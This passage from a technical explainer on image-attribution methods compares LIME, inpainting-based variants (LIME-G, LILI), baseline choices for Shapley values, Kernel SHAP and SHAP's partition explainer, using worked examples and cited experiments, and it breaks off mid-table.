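In a larger experiment, Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs with 500 masks each, painted the hidden superpixels grey, and recorded the network's most probable class for each of the 100,000 perturbed images. About 20.5% of the images fell into three of the 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a ruffled greyish mushroom). An even spread would put 0.3% there. When they instead filled the hidden regions with content from a generative inpainter, a neural network trained to complete photographs, the distribution across classes became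 almost uniform.

As a result, many of LIME's 500 scores carry almost no information. If a masked dog looks like a jigsaw puzzle, its score for "dog" is near zero whichever superpixels the mask hides. In one example, the network labelled four of five grey-masked pictures of a kuvasz, a large white dog, "paper towel". When the same masked regions were inpainted instead, the probability of "kuvasz" often stayed high. It fell when the dog's eye disappeared, so the scores showed that the eye mattered.

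The experiment shows that grey holes push a classifier towards particular wrong answers, but not that every simple replacement does so equally. The histogram did not include LIME's default mean colours, which keep more of the picture's appearance than a uniform grey. Blur may also be milder. *PAMI* (2023), which presents a method that hides most of an image and keeps one part, reports that black or white filling made predictions unstable and moved images further from their original class than blur did. However, the replacements that disturb the classifier least also tend to leave the most evidence in the region they are meant to hide.

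### Filling the gap with a generative inpainter

Generative inpainting is meant to avoid this trade-off by replacing the region with something both different and believable. Agarwal and Nguyen created LIME-G by filling LIME's hidden regions with DeepFill, an inpainter trained on the same photograph collection as the classifier, and leaving the rest of LIME unchanged. They made the same change to the occlusion method that slides a grey square over the image.

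The maps were compared on localisation error and deletion score, and lower is better on both. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box drawn around the map's bright area overlaps too little with the object's true box. The deletion score is calculated as in the test on scanned documents, but with pixels removed instead of regions.

| Method | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 (scenes) |
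|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| Occlusion with inpainting | 38.95% | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| LIME with grey | 28.05% | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| LIME-G | 26.55% | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Random map | – | 0.208 | 0.215 |

Inpainting improved every score for deletion and for overlap with the object. The deletion results are more convincing, because overlap is weak evidence of what the classifier uses. The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant, which should if anything favour the maps made with grey. On scenes, occlusion with a grey square scored worse than a random map, but occlusion with inpainting scored better than one. On a third measure, the saliency metric, LIME with inpainting (LIME-G) was no better than LIME.

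In 2026, Lindl and colleagues revisited the idea with a newer inpainter, LaMa. Their method, LILI (leveraging inpainting for local interpretability), also leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. LIME needs about 1,000 perturbed images per explanation, so they chose LaMa over the best current inpainters, which use diffusion models and would take much longer. An explanation still took about 12 seconds, compared with 9 for LIME-G and 4.4 for plain LIME.

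They first checked how realistic the perturbed images were, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of a network's internal features for two sets of images, and a lower number means that the features are more similar. They compared 10,000 real photographs with five perturbed versions of each. LILI scored 6.7, LIME with mean colours 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5. By this measure, the DeepFill images used in LIME-G were less realistic than flat patches of colour, which casts doubt on the usual explanation of why LIME-G improved on LIME. An inpainter that redrew every hidden object perfectly would have an even lower FID without removing any of the objects, so a low FID doesn't prove that a replacement is good.

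To judge the maps they used the saliency metric. It draws the smallest rectangle around everything in the map above some threshold, enlarges that crop to full size and runs it through the classifier:

saliency score = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the crop's share of the image area and p is the probability of the class on the crop. Lower scores are better, and a small crop that the classifier still recognises scores low. For instance, a crop covering a quarter of the image with p = 0.8 scores −1.16. On 100 ImageNet photographs, LIME averaged −1.625, LIME-G between −1.637 and −1.744 depending on its settings, and LILI between −1.692 and −1.816.

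The best LILI setting beat LIME by a modest 0.19, equivalent to making the crop 17% smaller at equal probability. The middle half of LIME's scores spans 1.12, about six times that difference, and Lindl and colleagues picked the best of four settings using the same 100 images on which they report results. The metric also favours compact maps, so a correct map of a classifier that used two opposite corners would score poorly. The two papers reach opposite results on whether inpainting makes maps more repeatable.

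### When the inpainter redraws the evidence

An inpainter can restore the object that the mask was meant to remove. Lindl and colleagues show a photograph of three rose hips in which the mask covered the fruit but left slivers of red along its edge. The inpainter, LaMa, redrew the rose hips from these traces, and the classifier's confidence stayed high.

They enlarge each hidden region by a few pixels on every side before inpainting, to remove the traces too. With an extra 8 pixels, LaMa painted background instead, and the confidence fell sharply. But the enlarged regions overlap, so hiding one also hides a strip of its neighbours and mixes their effects. An enlargement of 3 pixels gave the best average saliency score, and 8 pixels gave the worst of the four LILI settings, even though 8 had worked for the rose hips.

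Invented content can also add evidence that was not in the original image. Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill to fill in the background around a visible bird, and it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. They concluded that DeepFill works for removing an object from a scene but not for filling in a scene around an object, which it was not trained to do. LIME's random masks require both, since some hide most of the object and others hide most of the background.

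Larger holes and better inpainters won't fully solve this, because a realistic picture of a cat's head has ears. Suppose an inpainter redraws the ear of the three-region cat whenever an eye is visible. Hiding the ear then doesn't lower the score, so the map shows the ear as irrelevant, although the classifier's formula gives it 0.2. An eye shown alone also scores 0.9 instead of 0.7, because it gets credit for the ear that the inpainter drew. Even a collar that the classifier ignores could get credit if it led the inpainter to draw a cat above it. The map then reflects both the classifier and the inpainter, and a reader cannot tell which of them made a region important.

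### Baselines for Shapley values

The literature on Shapley values calls the replacement a baseline and explains more clearly why the options disagree. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes three approaches. The baseline approach compares a region with one fixed replacement, such as a grey patch. The marginal approach averages the score over content from other images, whether or not it fits the scene, so a cat's eye might be replaced with sky, grass or part of a car. The conditional approach averages over content that is plausible given what remains visible, which for a cat's eye means other possible eyes. A generative inpainter roughly approximates the conditional approach, but it usually draws one possibility instead of averaging over many.

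Recent work on images still uses fixed baselines. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) defines its Shapley values with one, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) gives zeros and dataset means as the typical choices. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) fills hidden superpixels from the average of 50 random images in the dataset. Averaging 50 unrelated images cuts their contrast about sevenfold, so the result is close to a flat colour. This differs from the marginal approach, which would paste in each image separately and average the 50 scores, taking 50 times as many classifier runs.

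Most direct evidence on how much the baseline matters comes from data other than images. For tabular data, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values with a fixed baseline as highly sensitive to the choice of baseline, and notes that a neutral value rarely exists. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that simulate physical processes, recommends publishing the baseline with every map because different baselines answer different questions and their maps need not correlate. Changing the baseline hardly affected its faithfulness results, but the test judged each baseline's maps against a reference computed with that same baseline. Maps from different baselines could therefore all score well and still differ from one another.

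For a photograph, running the explanation with two replacements that fail in different ways is therefore worthwhile. If painting the snow black lowers the score but filling it with its own mean colour does not, the classifier may be using the snow's brightness rather than its texture. Painting an equally large patch of forest black also helps. If that lowers the score just as much, the black paint may have caused the drop, rather than the loss of the snow.

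## LIME: fitting a linear model to scores on randomly masked superpixels

With the regions and the replacement chosen, LIME fits a linear formula to the scores of the perturbed images. For an image with three regions, the formula is

g = constant + (slope of A) × a + (slope of B) × b + (slope of C) × c

where a, b and c are 1 for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one. LIME chooses the constant and the slopes so that g comes as close as possible to the classifier's scores, and each region's slope becomes its number in the attribution map. The formula is called a surrogate because it stands in for the classifier near one image.

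### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here x is the image, f is the classifier's score, and G is the family of formulas g allowed as explanations. L measures how badly g matches f on the perturbed images, and π gives more weight to those closer to x. Ω penalizes complicated formulas. The explanation ξ(x) is the g that minimizes L + Ω.

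This general definition would also allow other surrogates, such as decision trees. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues chose linear formulas and a weighted sum of squared errors:

L = sum over perturbed images of π × (f − g)²

LIME limits the explanation to at most K regions by setting Ω to infinity for any formula with more than K non-zero slopes. With K = 10 and 60 superpixels, there are about 75 billion ways to choose the ten regions, too many to try, so LIME uses a shortcut called K-LASSO. It starts with the lasso, a type of regression whose penalty sets many slopes to exactly zero, and relaxes the penalty until K regions have non-zero slopes. A weighted fit without the penalty then finds the slopes of those K regions.

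One example in the LIME paper is a photograph of a Labrador with an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 32%, "acoustic guitar" 24% and "Labrador" 21%. The map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was at least reasonable.

### The algorithm step by step

The code of the LIME package, which Ribeiro published alongside the paper, handles an image as follows unless the user changes the settings:

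1. Quickshift divides the image into superpixels. The package allows much longer links between pixels than scikit-image does by default (200 instead of 10), which gives fewer superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, counted about 60 per photograph on average.
2. The package makes a second copy of the image, with every superpixel painted in its own mean colour.
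3. It draws 1,000 masks by tossing a fair coin for each superpixel, then changes the first mask to all ones so that the original image is always in the sample.
4. For each mask, it pastes the painted superpixels over the hidden ones and runs the classifier.
5. It gives each perturbed image a weight according to how close its mask is to the all-ones mask.
6. It fits the linear formula to the 1,000 scores by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squares of the slopes.
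7. It highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive slopes.

The classifier returns the probabilities of all classes at once, so the package can reuse the same 1,000 runs for several classes. By default, it fits a separate linear model for each of the five most probable classes. The explanation image omits superpixels with negative slopes, which count against the class, unless the user asks for them.

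The weight in step 5 depends on the cosine distance between the two masks, which for on/off masks is

d = 1 − √(share of regions visible)

and the weight is

π = √exp(−d² / 0.25²)

The number 0.25 is the kernel width. A smaller width makes the weight fall faster as more regions are hidden. The distance d counts hidden regions regardless of size, so hiding a superpixel that covers half the picture lowers the weight as much as hiding a tiny one. The documentation of VisuaLIME, another implementation, describes this distance as only a rough approximation and warns against using it when segments differ greatly in size.

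The ridge penalty has little effect with 1,000 masks, where it shrinks the slopes by about 1%. With 100 masks it shrinks them by about 7%. It shrinks all the slopes by a similar factor, so their order hardly changes.

### The paper's LIME and the package's LIME

The package differs from the 2016 paper at almost every step:

| Choice | Paper | Package default |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | Draw the number of regions at random, then which ones | Toss a coin for each region |
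| Replacement | Grey | Mean colour of the superpixel |
| Distance | L2 (straight-line) distance | Cosine distance between masks |
| Weight | exp(−D²/σ²) | √exp(−d²/0.25²) |
| Fit | Lasso picks K regions, then least squares | Ridge regression on all regions |
| Display | K = 10 regions | Top five positive regions |

The sampling difference in the first row greatly affects what "local" means. If the number of visible superpixels is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 50, about one mask in eight shows at least 45 of the 50. If a coin toss decides whether each superpixel is visible, the chance is about two in a billion. Among 1,000 coin-toss masks, the fullest one apart from the original image usually shows about 36 superpixels. The package therefore fits its linear model almost entirely to images with roughly half their content missing, and no choice of weights can make up for the lack of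 nearly intact ones.

Other packages make further changes. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image*, a wrapper around the original package, sets the kernel width to 25 instead of 0.25. The cosine distance is never more than 1, so every mask has a weight above 0.999 and the weighting has practically no effect. Xplique, another explanation library, defaults to 150 masks, Euclidean distance, a kernel width of 45 and a ridge penalty twice as strong. "LIME with default settings" can mean different calculations, so a paper that reports a LIME map should name the package.

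### LIME on the three-region cat

In the three-region cat example, with equal weights and unlimited masks, each region's slope is the average score with the region visible minus the average score with it hidden. The slope is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for an eye and 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.2 for the ear, so LIME ranks the eyes above the ear.

The package's kernel gives the eight masks these weights:

| Regions visible | Number of masks | Distance d | Weight of each |
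|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 |

With these weights and no ridge penalty, the slopes are about 0.14 for each eye and 0.20 for the ear. The ear now has a larger slope than either eye, although the classifier and its scores are the same.

The order flips because an eye affects the score only when the other eye is hidden. Two of the eight masks hide both eyes, and they are the only evidence that a high cat score requires at least one visible eye. These two masks make up 25% of the total weight when all masks are weighted equally, but only 6% under the kernel. The ear adds 0.2 to the score whichever other regions are hidden, so its coefficient falls very little when the weights change.

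As the kernel narrows further, the slopes approach 0, 0 and 0.2, the same as occlusion's, because only the full image and the masks that hide a single region still count. As it widens, they approach 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the slopes found by weighting all masks equally. On this image, DIANNA's width of 25 would rank the eyes first, while the original package's width of 0.25 ranks the ear first.

The reversal depends on the image having very few regions. Suppose the picture had 47 more regions with no effect on the score, making 50 in all. A typical coin-toss mask would show about 25 of them and have a weight of 0.5, and few masks would have a weight far from 0.5. Masks hiding both eyes would have about 23% of the total weight, and each eye's slope would be about 0.29, well above the ear's 0.2. So at the usual number of superpixels, the package's default weighting changes the slopes much less than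 in the small example.

### What LIME returns when the answer is known

There is no known correct explanation of a real network's decision to compare with, so Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers simple enough to read. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews using at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words these models used. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. These tests used 15,000 samples per explanation, far more than the 1,000 used by the image package.

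Garreau and Mardaoui worked out mathematically what the package's image version returns. They first proved that as the number of masks grows, the slopes converge to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the image and the settings. The number of masks that guarantees this grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, multiplied by e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the second factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a run with 1,000 masks. In their experiments on simple classifiers, however, 1,000 masks gave slopes close to the predicted values.

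For a very wide kernel, the fixed values have a simple form:

slope of region j = 2 × (average score with j visible − average score overall)

For a cat's eye this is 2 × (0.8 − 0.65) = 0.3, as before. The first average is the region's RISE score, so LIME with equal weights ranks regions in the same order as RISE if both use the same regions and coin-toss masks.

If a classifier's score is the sum of two parts, each of its LIME slopes is the sum of the corresponding slopes for those parts. The cat's score is the sum of an eye term, an ear term and a constant, so each term can be explained separately. Doing this reveals a small flaw, because fitting LIME to the eye term alone with the package's kernel gives the ear a slope of about −0.005, although the ear does not appear in that term.

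**Linear classifiers.** If the score is itself a weighted sum of pixel values, with a coefficient λ for each pixel, then

slope of region j = sum over its pixels of λ × (pixel value − replacement value)

The kernel width makes no difference here. Garreau and Mardaoui consider this formula sensible, since a region gets a large slope if it has large coefficients and differs from its replacement. The formula also explains why LIME missed the snow in the ski-slope example when it used its default replacement, the mean colour of each superpixel. If all the pixels of a superpixel have the same coefficient, their differences from the mean colour add up to zero, so the slope is zero even if the snow has shadows and bright patches.

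**Shape detectors.** Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a classifier that returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies in one superpixel and hidden regions turn black, LIME correctly gives that superpixel a slope of 1 and the rest 0. If the shape spans p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets a slope of about 1/2^(p−1), which is 0.5 for two superpixels, 0.25 for three and 0.06 for five. A superpixel gets this slope even if it contains only a sliver of the shape.

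When a classifier needs several superpixels at once, LIME divides the importance evenly among them, but the total also shrinks as their number grows. Two superpixels share 1.0 between them, while five share only 0.31, even though hiding any one of the five drops the score from 1 to 0. If each superpixel is hidden with probability 1/2, only about one mask in 1,000 leaves a shape spread over ten superpixels fully visible, so nearly all the scores LIME uses would be 0. A classifier that needs many parts at once is therefore hard for LIME to explain, particularly when the superpixels are small.

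### The link to integrated gradients

The formula for linear classifiers suggests a shortcut for neural networks, which is to estimate LIME's slopes from integrated gradients. This explanation method needs the network's derivatives. It averages each pixel's gradient along a straight line from a replacement image to the original, then multiplies the average by the change in the pixel's value. If the network were roughly linear between the two images, the sum of the integrated gradients over a superpixel's pixels would be close to LIME's slope for that superpixel.

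Garreau and Mardaoui tested this by comparing the five highest-ranked superpixels from each method on 1,000 images per data set. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either list. Two random lists would score about 0.05.

| Network | Images | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) | 0.99 |
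| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet photographs | 0.35 |

An index of 0.43 means that the lists share about three of their five superpixels. That is far above chance, but too low for one method to replace the other on a modern network. The near-perfect agreement came from a network that classified only 35% of images correctly. The link also requires a smooth classifier. A random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients would therefore give zero for every region, while LIME might not.

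Where gradients are available, the shortcut needs only 20 gradient computations, compared with LIME's 1,000 runs. It also helps explain LIME's slopes, which describe a region's average effect as it changes from the original to its replacement. The local slope at the original image could be quite different.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known demonstration of LIME on images, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

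They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, and answered the questions again. Three independent judges decided whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

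| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a likely feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and the researchers knew what the classifier used, which is a rare strength. However, no comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some students may have changed their minds simply because they had more time to think. The flaw was also easy for LIME to show, since snow covers large areas and the researchers deliberately made it the main difference between the classes.

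Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, re-examined the example using a photograph of a husky in snow. They pointed out that filling each snow superpixel with its mean colour produces an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow, so they doubted what LIME's explanation implied about the snow's importance.

Their criticism applies more to the package than to the original study. They ran a standard Inception v3 network, which had not been trained to separate wolves from huskies by their backgrounds, and the 2016 paper describes grey replacements instead of mean colours. If replaced snow still looked like snow, LIME would underestimate its importance, but the original explanation highlighted it. The 60 extra photographs had already shown that the wolf classifier relied on snow. However, someone who ran today's package on that classifier with the default mean-colour replacement might miss this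 reliance.

Sokol and Flach's experiment also shows that the replacement colour strongly affects the predicted probability of the dog. Inception v3 gave the whole photograph an 83% probability of "Eskimo dog". When they replaced everything except the top-ranked segment with mean colours, the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it fell to 9%, and "Siberian husky" came first at 59%. LIME ranked the same two segments highest under both replacements, but in opposite order.

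### What a linear formula cannot express

A linear formula gives each region one slope, which applies whatever else is visible, so it cannot describe regions that substitute for or depend on one another. The equal-weight formula for the cat is

g = 0.25 + 0.3a + 0.3b + 0.2c

This formula gives the full image a score of 1.05, which is impossible for a probability, and a fully hidden image a score of 0.25 instead of 0.1. It also predicts that hiding one eye lowers the score by 0.3 and hiding both lowers it by 0.6. Hiding both does lower the score by 0.6, but hiding only one doesn't change it.

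Sokol and Flach found the same problem in the husky photograph. LIME gave the top two segments slopes of about 0.41 and 0.33. When only the first was visible and the rest were replaced with mean colours, "Eskimo dog" scored 77%. Adding the second segment raised the score to 81%, an increase of 4 percentage points rather than the 33 its slope would suggest. Adjacent segments of one animal often carry overlapping evidence, so this is unlikely to be rare.

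One proposal is to replace the linear formula with a regression tree, which branches on whether particular regions are visible. A tree for the cat could split first on eye A, then, if eye A is hidden, on eye B, and finally, on every branch, on the ear. Its six end points would reproduce all eight scores exactly. A tree can also cover several classes at once, whereas LIME fits them separately. However, a tree that captured every combination of 50 regions could need 2^50 end points. A tree small enough to read must leave out most combinations, as LIME does, though it can keep the few that matter most.

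### How to read R²

Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating how faithful the linear formula is and showing this estimate to the user. The LIME package's documentation lists one, called "score", among the results of each fit. It is R² (the share of variation explained), calculated with the kernel's weights. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the formula does no better than a constant. The picture of highlighted superpixels doesn't include the score, so users have to look it up.

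A low R² is a warning that the slopes leave out much of the classifier's behaviour. In the test on scanned documents, even the best division left 43% of the variation unexplained. But R² is a poor guide to which explanation is better, as the three-region cat shows:

| Kernel | Slope of each eye | Slope of ear | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Width 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
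| Width 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

With the narrowest kernel, the linear model fits almost perfectly but misses the eyes almost completely. The fit is this good because the kernel gives almost no weight to the masks that a linear formula cannot match. The documentation of ELI5, another explanation package, warns that a high score may only mean that the generated examples are too easy, or that the similarity measure makes the neighbourhood too small to be interesting. Choosing the kernel width by maximising R² would therefore be a mistake.

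R² also tends to be too high when there are few masks, because LIME calculates it on the same scores it used for the fit. If a classifier returned pure noise, the formula would still have an R² of about 0.06 with 60 superpixels and 1,000 masks, and about 0.4 with Xplique's default of 150 masks. Calculating R² on a fresh set of masks removes this error but requires some extra classifier runs. Even then, R² only measures how well the formula predicts scores on perturbed images. If those images look like jigsaw puzzles to the classifier, the formula may fit well without explaining the classifier's decision on the original image.

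## SHAP: sharing the score among regions by Shapley and Owen values

LIME's slopes do not have to add up to the score. In the three-region cat example, its equal-weight formula predicted 1.05 for the full image, whose true score is 0.9. SHAP instead takes the difference between the score of the full image and the score with everything hidden, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and divides exactly that amount among the regions.

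The rule for dividing it is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose we start with everything hidden and reveal the regions one at a time in random order. Each region gets credit for the change in the score when it appears. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The cat has six:

| Order of appearance | A (eye) | B (eye) | C (ear) |
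|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Whichever eye appears first gets the whole 0.6, and each eye comes first in half of the orders. The shares add up to 0.8.

With M regions, the formula for region i is

φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

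where |S| is the number of regions in S and f(S) is the score when only S is visible. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. For eye A, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together. The eye adds 0.6 in the first and third cases and nothing in the others, so its value is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

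An exact calculation needs the score of every mask. That takes eight runs for the cat and about 10¹⁵ for an image with 50 superpixels.

### The axioms

Many rules would divide 0.8 among three regions. The case for Shapley's is that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the score of the full image minus the score with everything hidden.
- Symmetry: two regions that add the same amount in every context get equal shares.
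- Dummy: a region that never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two parts, each region's share is the sum of its shares of the two parts.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. They call efficiency "local accuracy" and add consistency, which means that if a region adds at least as much to one classifier's score as to another's, whichever other regions are visible, its share must be at least as large for the first classifier as for the second. They conclude that any other method that gives each region one number and adds the numbers up must violate local accuracy or consistency.

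LIME can violate both local accuracy and consistency. Its predicted score of 1.05 violates the first. With the package's kernel, LIME also gave the ear a slope of −0.005 for the part of the score that depends only on the eyes. The ear adds nothing to that part, just as it adds nothing to a classifier that ignores the image, so consistency requires a slope of zero in both cases.

The axioms do not specify how to divide the image or what to put in a hidden region. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the conditional approach to hidden content. They justify using a single fixed replacement instead by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear, but image classifiers are not linear.

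The score with everything hidden may not be close to zero. In SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer*, the model gives a fully hidden picture of an egret a probability of 20% for "nematode", a kind of worm, and 0.04% for "American egret". A map for "nematode" would therefore mostly show how the visible bird lowers that 20%.

### Kernel SHAP and its relation to LIME

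Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it uses the right weights. Their version, Kernel SHAP, fits the same linear formula to the scores of randomly masked images by least squares. A mask that shows k of the M regions gets the weight

π = (M − 1) ÷ [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of masks that show exactly k regions. The weight is infinite at k = 0 and k = M, so the formula must match the fully hidden and the full image exactly. In practice, the program sets the constant to the score with everything hidden and makes the shares add up to the remaining difference, then fits the other masks under that constraint.

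For the cat, each of the six remaining masks has a weight of 1/3. The least-squares solution under the constraint is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the averages over the six orders.

With 50 regions, the Shapley kernel puts 53% of its finite weight on masks that show at most five regions or hide at most five. The 100 masks that show or hide a single region together get 23%, while masks that show 20 to 30 regions get only 10%. By contrast, LIME chooses which regions to show by coin toss, so 88% of its masks show 20 to 30 regions, and its own kernel hardly changes this.

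*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes LIME and Kernel SHAP as ways of approximating the classifier with a linear formula. Both minimise the average squared error over on/off masks. They differ in the neighbourhood, meaning how much each mask counts in the average. LIME uses its exponential kernel and Kernel SHAP uses the Shapley kernel, whose two infinite weights impose the constraint on the sum. LIME's software package also penalises large slopes, while Lundberg and Lee's regression has no penalty.

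The choice of neighbourhood determines where the formula is wrong. For the cat, SHAP and equal-weight LIME have the same slopes, but the constant is 0.1 for SHAP and 0.25 for LIME. LIME's formula misses the true score by 0.15 on all eight masks. SHAP's formula is exact on the four masks that show both eyes or neither, and misses by 0.3 on the four that show one eye. No linear formula can keep all eight errors below 0.15. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Among all such formulas, there is a smallest achievable worst error over all inputs. However well a formula fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least that large.

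In their experiments on tables of health and credit data, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion did best when the test replaced features with zero, as these methods do themselves. Two gradient methods did best when the test added random noise. A test that hides regions therefore favours methods that also hide them.

The LIME and SHAP slopes also differ when three or more regions depend on one another. Consider a classifier f = abc, which scores 1 if A, B and C are all visible and 0 otherwise. Equal-weight LIME gives each region 1/4, so its slopes add up to only 3/4. Each region is the last to appear, and so raises the score from 0 to 1, in a third of the orders, which makes each Shapley value 1/3. When a classifier needs five superpixels at once, LIME with a wide kernel gives each about 0.06 and SHAP gives each 0.2. SHAP therefore avoids the shrinking total that made such classifiers hard to explain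 with LIME, at least when it has enough masks to estimate the shares.

### What the SHAP package does with images

Some accounts describe SHAP as scoring single pixels. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, for example, lists a "SHAP" that treats every pixel as an independent player, so the computation doubles with each added pixel. It also reports that this method took 3.65 seconds on a 224 by 224 image, which is too short for an exact calculation over 50,176 pixels.

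For images, the SHAP package uses its partition explainer by default. The explainer repeatedly halves the image into smaller rectangles, which form a tree with the whole image at the top and single pixels at the bottom. It then computes Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for players who belong to teams. When the explainer scores a region, that region's team can be partly visible, but every other team is either wholly visible or wholly hidden.

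Rashid and colleagues give the calculation as a recursion. Let T be a rectangle with halves T1 and T2, and let Q be whatever is visible outside T. For a pixel i in T1,

Ω_i(Q, T) = ½ × Ω_i(Q, T1) + ½ × Ω_i(Q and T2, T1)

If the program does not cut T any further, then

Ω_i(Q, T) = [f(Q and T) − f(Q)] ÷ (number of pixels in T)

The program measures T1's effect on the score twice, once with the other half, T2, hidden and once with it visible, and averages the two results. It does the same for T2, then repeats the procedure inside each half.

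For an image cut into four quarters, the explainer uses 12 of the 16 possible masks. It leaves out the four that show exactly one quarter from each half. This saves time, but it means the explainer cannot detect an effect that appears only when, say, the top left and top right quarters are visible without the rest.

### Four to the power of the depth, or quadratic

Cutting a rectangle takes two new runs of the classifier and creates four smaller problems, one for each half with the other half hidden or visible. The number of runs for d complete levels is therefore

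a(d) = 4 × a(d − 1) + 2, which gives a(d) = (2/3) × (4^d − 1)

(The paper's solution has 4^(d − 1), but the recurrence gives 4^d.) Rashid and colleagues call this growth exponential, and SHAP's documentation calls the exact runtime quadratic. Both are right, because the growth is exponential in the number of levels, d, and quadratic in the number of regions, n. A tree with d levels has n = 2^d regions at the bottom, so 4^d = n².

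On a 224 by 224 image, including one run each for the full and the fully hidden picture, the numbers are:

| Complete levels | Rectangles | Size in pixels | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 112 × 112 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 112 × 56 | 44 |
| 4 | 16 | 56 × 56 | 172 |
| 5 | 32 | 56 × 28 | 684 |
| 6 | 64 | 28 × 28 | 2,732 |
| 7 | 128 | 28 × 14 | 10,924 |

Going down to single pixels would take about 1.7 billion runs. That is far fewer than 2^50,176, but still out of reach.

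### How max_evals sets the detail

The user limits the number of runs with a setting called max_evals, which is 500 by default. SHAP's tutorial recommends 300 to 500 for sufficient detail. Its two examples use 100 and 5,000, although the code comments give 500 for both. If the program cut every rectangle equally, 500 runs would complete four levels, dividing the picture into 16 equal rectangles. With 5,000 runs it would complete six levels, and even 10,000 would not complete the seventh.

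The program cuts some rectangles more finely than others. According to *_partition.py*, the explainer's source file in SHAP, it keeps a queue of rectangles, each paired with a context, meaning what is visible outside it. It multiplies each pair's change in the score by the pair's weight in the final average, then cuts the rectangle with the largest product, breaking ties at random. The weight halves at every level, so a small rectangle has to change the score a lot to stay near the front of the queue.

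When the program has used up its runs, it spreads each remaining rectangle's share evenly over that rectangle's pixels. Suppose a 56 by 56 rectangle has a share of 0.2, all of it due to an ear that fills a tenth of the area. The map gives the ear 0.02 and the wall behind it 0.18. The same rectangle may appear in several contexts, and if the program has cut it in some but not in others, the map mixes fine detail with an even background.

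This way of choosing has two weaknesses. First, if one part of a rectangle raises the score by 0.3 and another part lowers it by 0.3, the rectangle as a whole doesn't change the score, so it goes to the back of the queue and both parts may stay at zero on the map. Second, when the user asks for several classes at once, the program ranks the rectangles by the largest change in any class's score. The tutorial explains the four most probable classes together, so some of the finest detail in the map for "American egret" is where the score for "flamingo" changed.

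### The tree changes the answer

Owen values differ from Shapley values even with an unlimited budget. For f = abc, the shares depend on which regions the tree puts together:

| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
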